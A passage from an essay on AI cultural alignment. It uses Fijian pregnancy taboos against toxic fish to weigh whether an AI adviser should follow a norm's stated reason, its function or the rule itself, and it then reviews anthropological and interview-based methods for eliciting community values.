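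Five kinds of animal on the checklist are known to be toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. At least 87 percent of 70 mothers said each was taboo during pregnancy. Five other foods, including octopus and freshwater eel, were taboo for between 13 and 37 percent. Fewer than 5 percent avoided any of the remaining seven. Avoiding the tabooed animals is a sacrifice, because moray eel and turtle are prized foods and the tabooed animals made up about 17 percent by weight of what the men speared.

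To test whether the taboos work, the Henrichs asked 75 women about 269 pregnancies and compared different periods of the same women's lives. They would have preferred to compare women who keep the taboos with women who don't, but almost everyone keeps them.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
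| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The third row matters because many women can't stand the smell of any fish in the first three months, which would protect them without a taboo. After those months, the rate was still nearly a third lower than usual. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this doesn't prove the taboos are responsible, since women may change other habits too, and the figures rely on memory. But breastfeeding women reported craving fish and needed more food, so one would otherwise expect them to get poisoned more often.

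When the team asked what would happen if a mother ate a forbidden animal, most women predicted harm to the baby, but they disagreed about what it would be. Their predictions included rough skin from eating shark and smelly joints from eating moray eel. Many said they didn't know, because they had never heard of anyone eating that animal while pregnant. Some said nothing would happen.

Most of the women correctly believe that these foods can hurt a baby, but their more specific explanations vary and are often false. They also recognize "poison fish", and the symptoms they describe closely match ciguatera. But they don't put sharks or turtles in that category, and avoid them anyway.

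When asked how they had learned the taboos, 77 percent of the women mentioned their mothers, 61 percent their grandmothers, and only 4 percent experience. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women first acquire the taboo and then pick up stories about what happens to those who break it. This looks like Cushman's process carried out by a whole community, in which people avoid the fish and then conclude that it must be harmful. They are right that the fish is harmful but wrong about its effect on the joints.

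The avoidance is also a norm. Most women said that the community would be angry with someone who broke a taboo, and that people would go and advise or scold her. More than half the time, they said these people would explain that she could hurt the baby. A system that recorded only that she was scolded would miss this explanation.

Nineteen percent of the women extended the pregnancy taboo to freshwater eels, which are harmless. The Henrichs suspect that women who had heard conflicting advice generalized from the moray eel, which looks similar. In support of this, the women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the usual view of other foods 87 percent of the time, against 93 percent for the rest. A learner that generalized by resemblance would make the same mistake, but so would one that accurately copied these women.

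### A fish that has passed a test

Suppose a clinic on the island can test a moray eel for ciguatera toxins. The eel passes, and a pregnant woman asks an AI system whether she may eat it. The taboo forbids it, but the reasons for the taboo may not apply to this eel.

One answer is to follow the reason the women give. If the point is to protect the baby, and the eel can't hurt the baby, then the norm's purpose no longer gives them a reason to avoid eating it. This has the advantage of holding people to a standard they accept. But a woman who fears smelly joints may reasonably say that the clinic didn't test for those. And someone who has always avoided moray eel without knowing why hasn't given the system a reason it can apply to new cases.

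A second answer is to go by the taboo's function. On the Henrichs' account, the taboo persists because it protects mothers and babies from toxins, so an eel free of toxins is a harmless exception. An adviser who knows about the toxins can also help with cases that the women's stories don't cover. But the function is an outsider's hypothesis, and the evidence for it is good but not conclusive. The function also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, which matters because real tests for these toxins are expensive and often unreliable. If 10 eels in 100 were dangerous and the test caught 8 of them, 2 of the 92 that passed would still be dangerous. Whether a good meal is worth a risk of about 2 percent depends on what the woman and her family care about.

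A norm's function isn't always people's reason for holding it. In Kerala, the function of the farmers' practice was to fit the herd to the farm, but the farmers would have rejected that as a reason for letting a calf die.

A third answer is to follow the rule and ask the people who hold it, which leaves the decision with them. In the eel case, the pregnant woman gives up one meal on an island where most kinds of fish are permitted. She avoids a scolding from neighbors who can't see that the eel has passed a test, and other pregnant women don't copy her by eating an eel that hasn't passed one.

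| New case | Follow the rationale | Follow the function | Keep to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moray eel passes a toxin test | Eat it, if the test covers the feared harm | Eat it, if the remaining risk is low enough | Avoid it |
| A permitted kind of fish becomes toxic | Avoid it | Avoid it | Eat it |
| Feed for the calves runs short in Kerala | Share it among them | Let the males starve | Slaughter none; the rule doesn't say which to feed |

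The second row is a serious objection to always following the rule. Coral bleaching is probably making ciguatera more common, so a fish that was safe for the grandmothers may not be safe now. A system that had this information and didn't warn the women because no taboo mentioned the fish would fail them by their own standards. Here the rationale and the function agree, and the system should warn them at once.

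For the tested eel, it seems best for the system to follow the rule and ask people about it, as long as it tells them what it knows, including how often the test misses a dangerous eel. The system would also have to decide whom to ask. On part of the island, almost a quarter of the women had learned taboos from *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" known for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. In the village of Bukama, where about three-quarters of the adults work at a luxury hotel, nobody mentioned these wise women.

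Whoever answers will probably never have considered a tested eel before, so they may invent their answer on the spot, as people did in the experiments on confabulation. That matters less here because their task is to decide how their rule should apply from now on, not to report what they already thought. They can do that even if they are wrong about how the rule began.

### Anthropologists' methods for AI

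Several researchers want AI developers to work more like anthropologists. Most of them appeal to "thick description", which Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of an eyelid. A thin description records only that movement, while a thick one includes what it meant to the people there. Geertz's best-known example is the Balinese cockfight, where men bet far more than the odds could justify. In Schmer-Galunder's retelling (*Culture in the Code*, 2026), the bets make sense as displays of loyalty and ways of saving face.

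Schmer-Galunder argues for "thick alignment", a term from the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and against the assumption that developers can infer values from behavior, quantify them and then optimize them. Schmer-Galunder also wants the affected communities to have more say in interpreting their own values. The criticism of that assumption is strong, and the betting would mislead an IRL system that had features only for money. But thick alignment is less complete as a method. Fieldwork takes one to three years of living with people, which Schmer-Galunder calls impractical for AI. A thick description is also one scholar's interpretation, and Geertz's readers have long asked how anyone could tell if it were wrong. Developers could apply Harris's check for emic rules and see whether the description predicts what members will say about a case it didn't discuss, such as the tested eel.

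Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, make a more limited proposal, which they don't test. Developers would choose a specific cultural setting instead of a whole culture, aim for answers that reflect the meanings a user's request implies, and evaluate those answers through ethnographic study and user feedback. They note that people struggle to put their own culture into words, which is a good reason to observe people as well as ask them.

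Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-choice survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, and compared its answers with those of real respondents. On a scale where higher means more similar, its score for China was 0.60 when it only picked an option, 0.68 when it reasoned first, and 0.65 when it wrote a piece such as an editorial or social media post. The other countries showed the same pattern, though the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. In the writing tasks, between 29 and 40 percent of the answers took no clear side. So the way a question is put to a model affects which values it expresses, as it does with people. However, the study only compared the model's opinions with survey answers and didn't look at the reasons for them.

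Interviews have produced more. In a 2024 study, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what people would pay attention to and turned their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which contexts. Eighty-nine percent felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the result fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. This method is close to eliciting people's reasons, and it let them endorse or correct the wording. But participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they act on those values, since many people in Sweden were satisfied with opinions they had never expressed.

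Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. A language model given a person's interview then predicted that person's answers to a long social survey. It was 85 percent as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. A model given only demographic facts, such as age and race, reached 71 percent.

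That is good evidence that interviews help predict people's answers to questions the interviewer never asked. It isn't yet evidence about a community's norms, because the predictions were about individuals and most of the questions were familiar. Both studies also interviewed Americans, whose arguments about abortion and politics are common in the text that language models learn from. An interviewer on Yasawa would have to start with more basic questions, such as which fish the norms cover.
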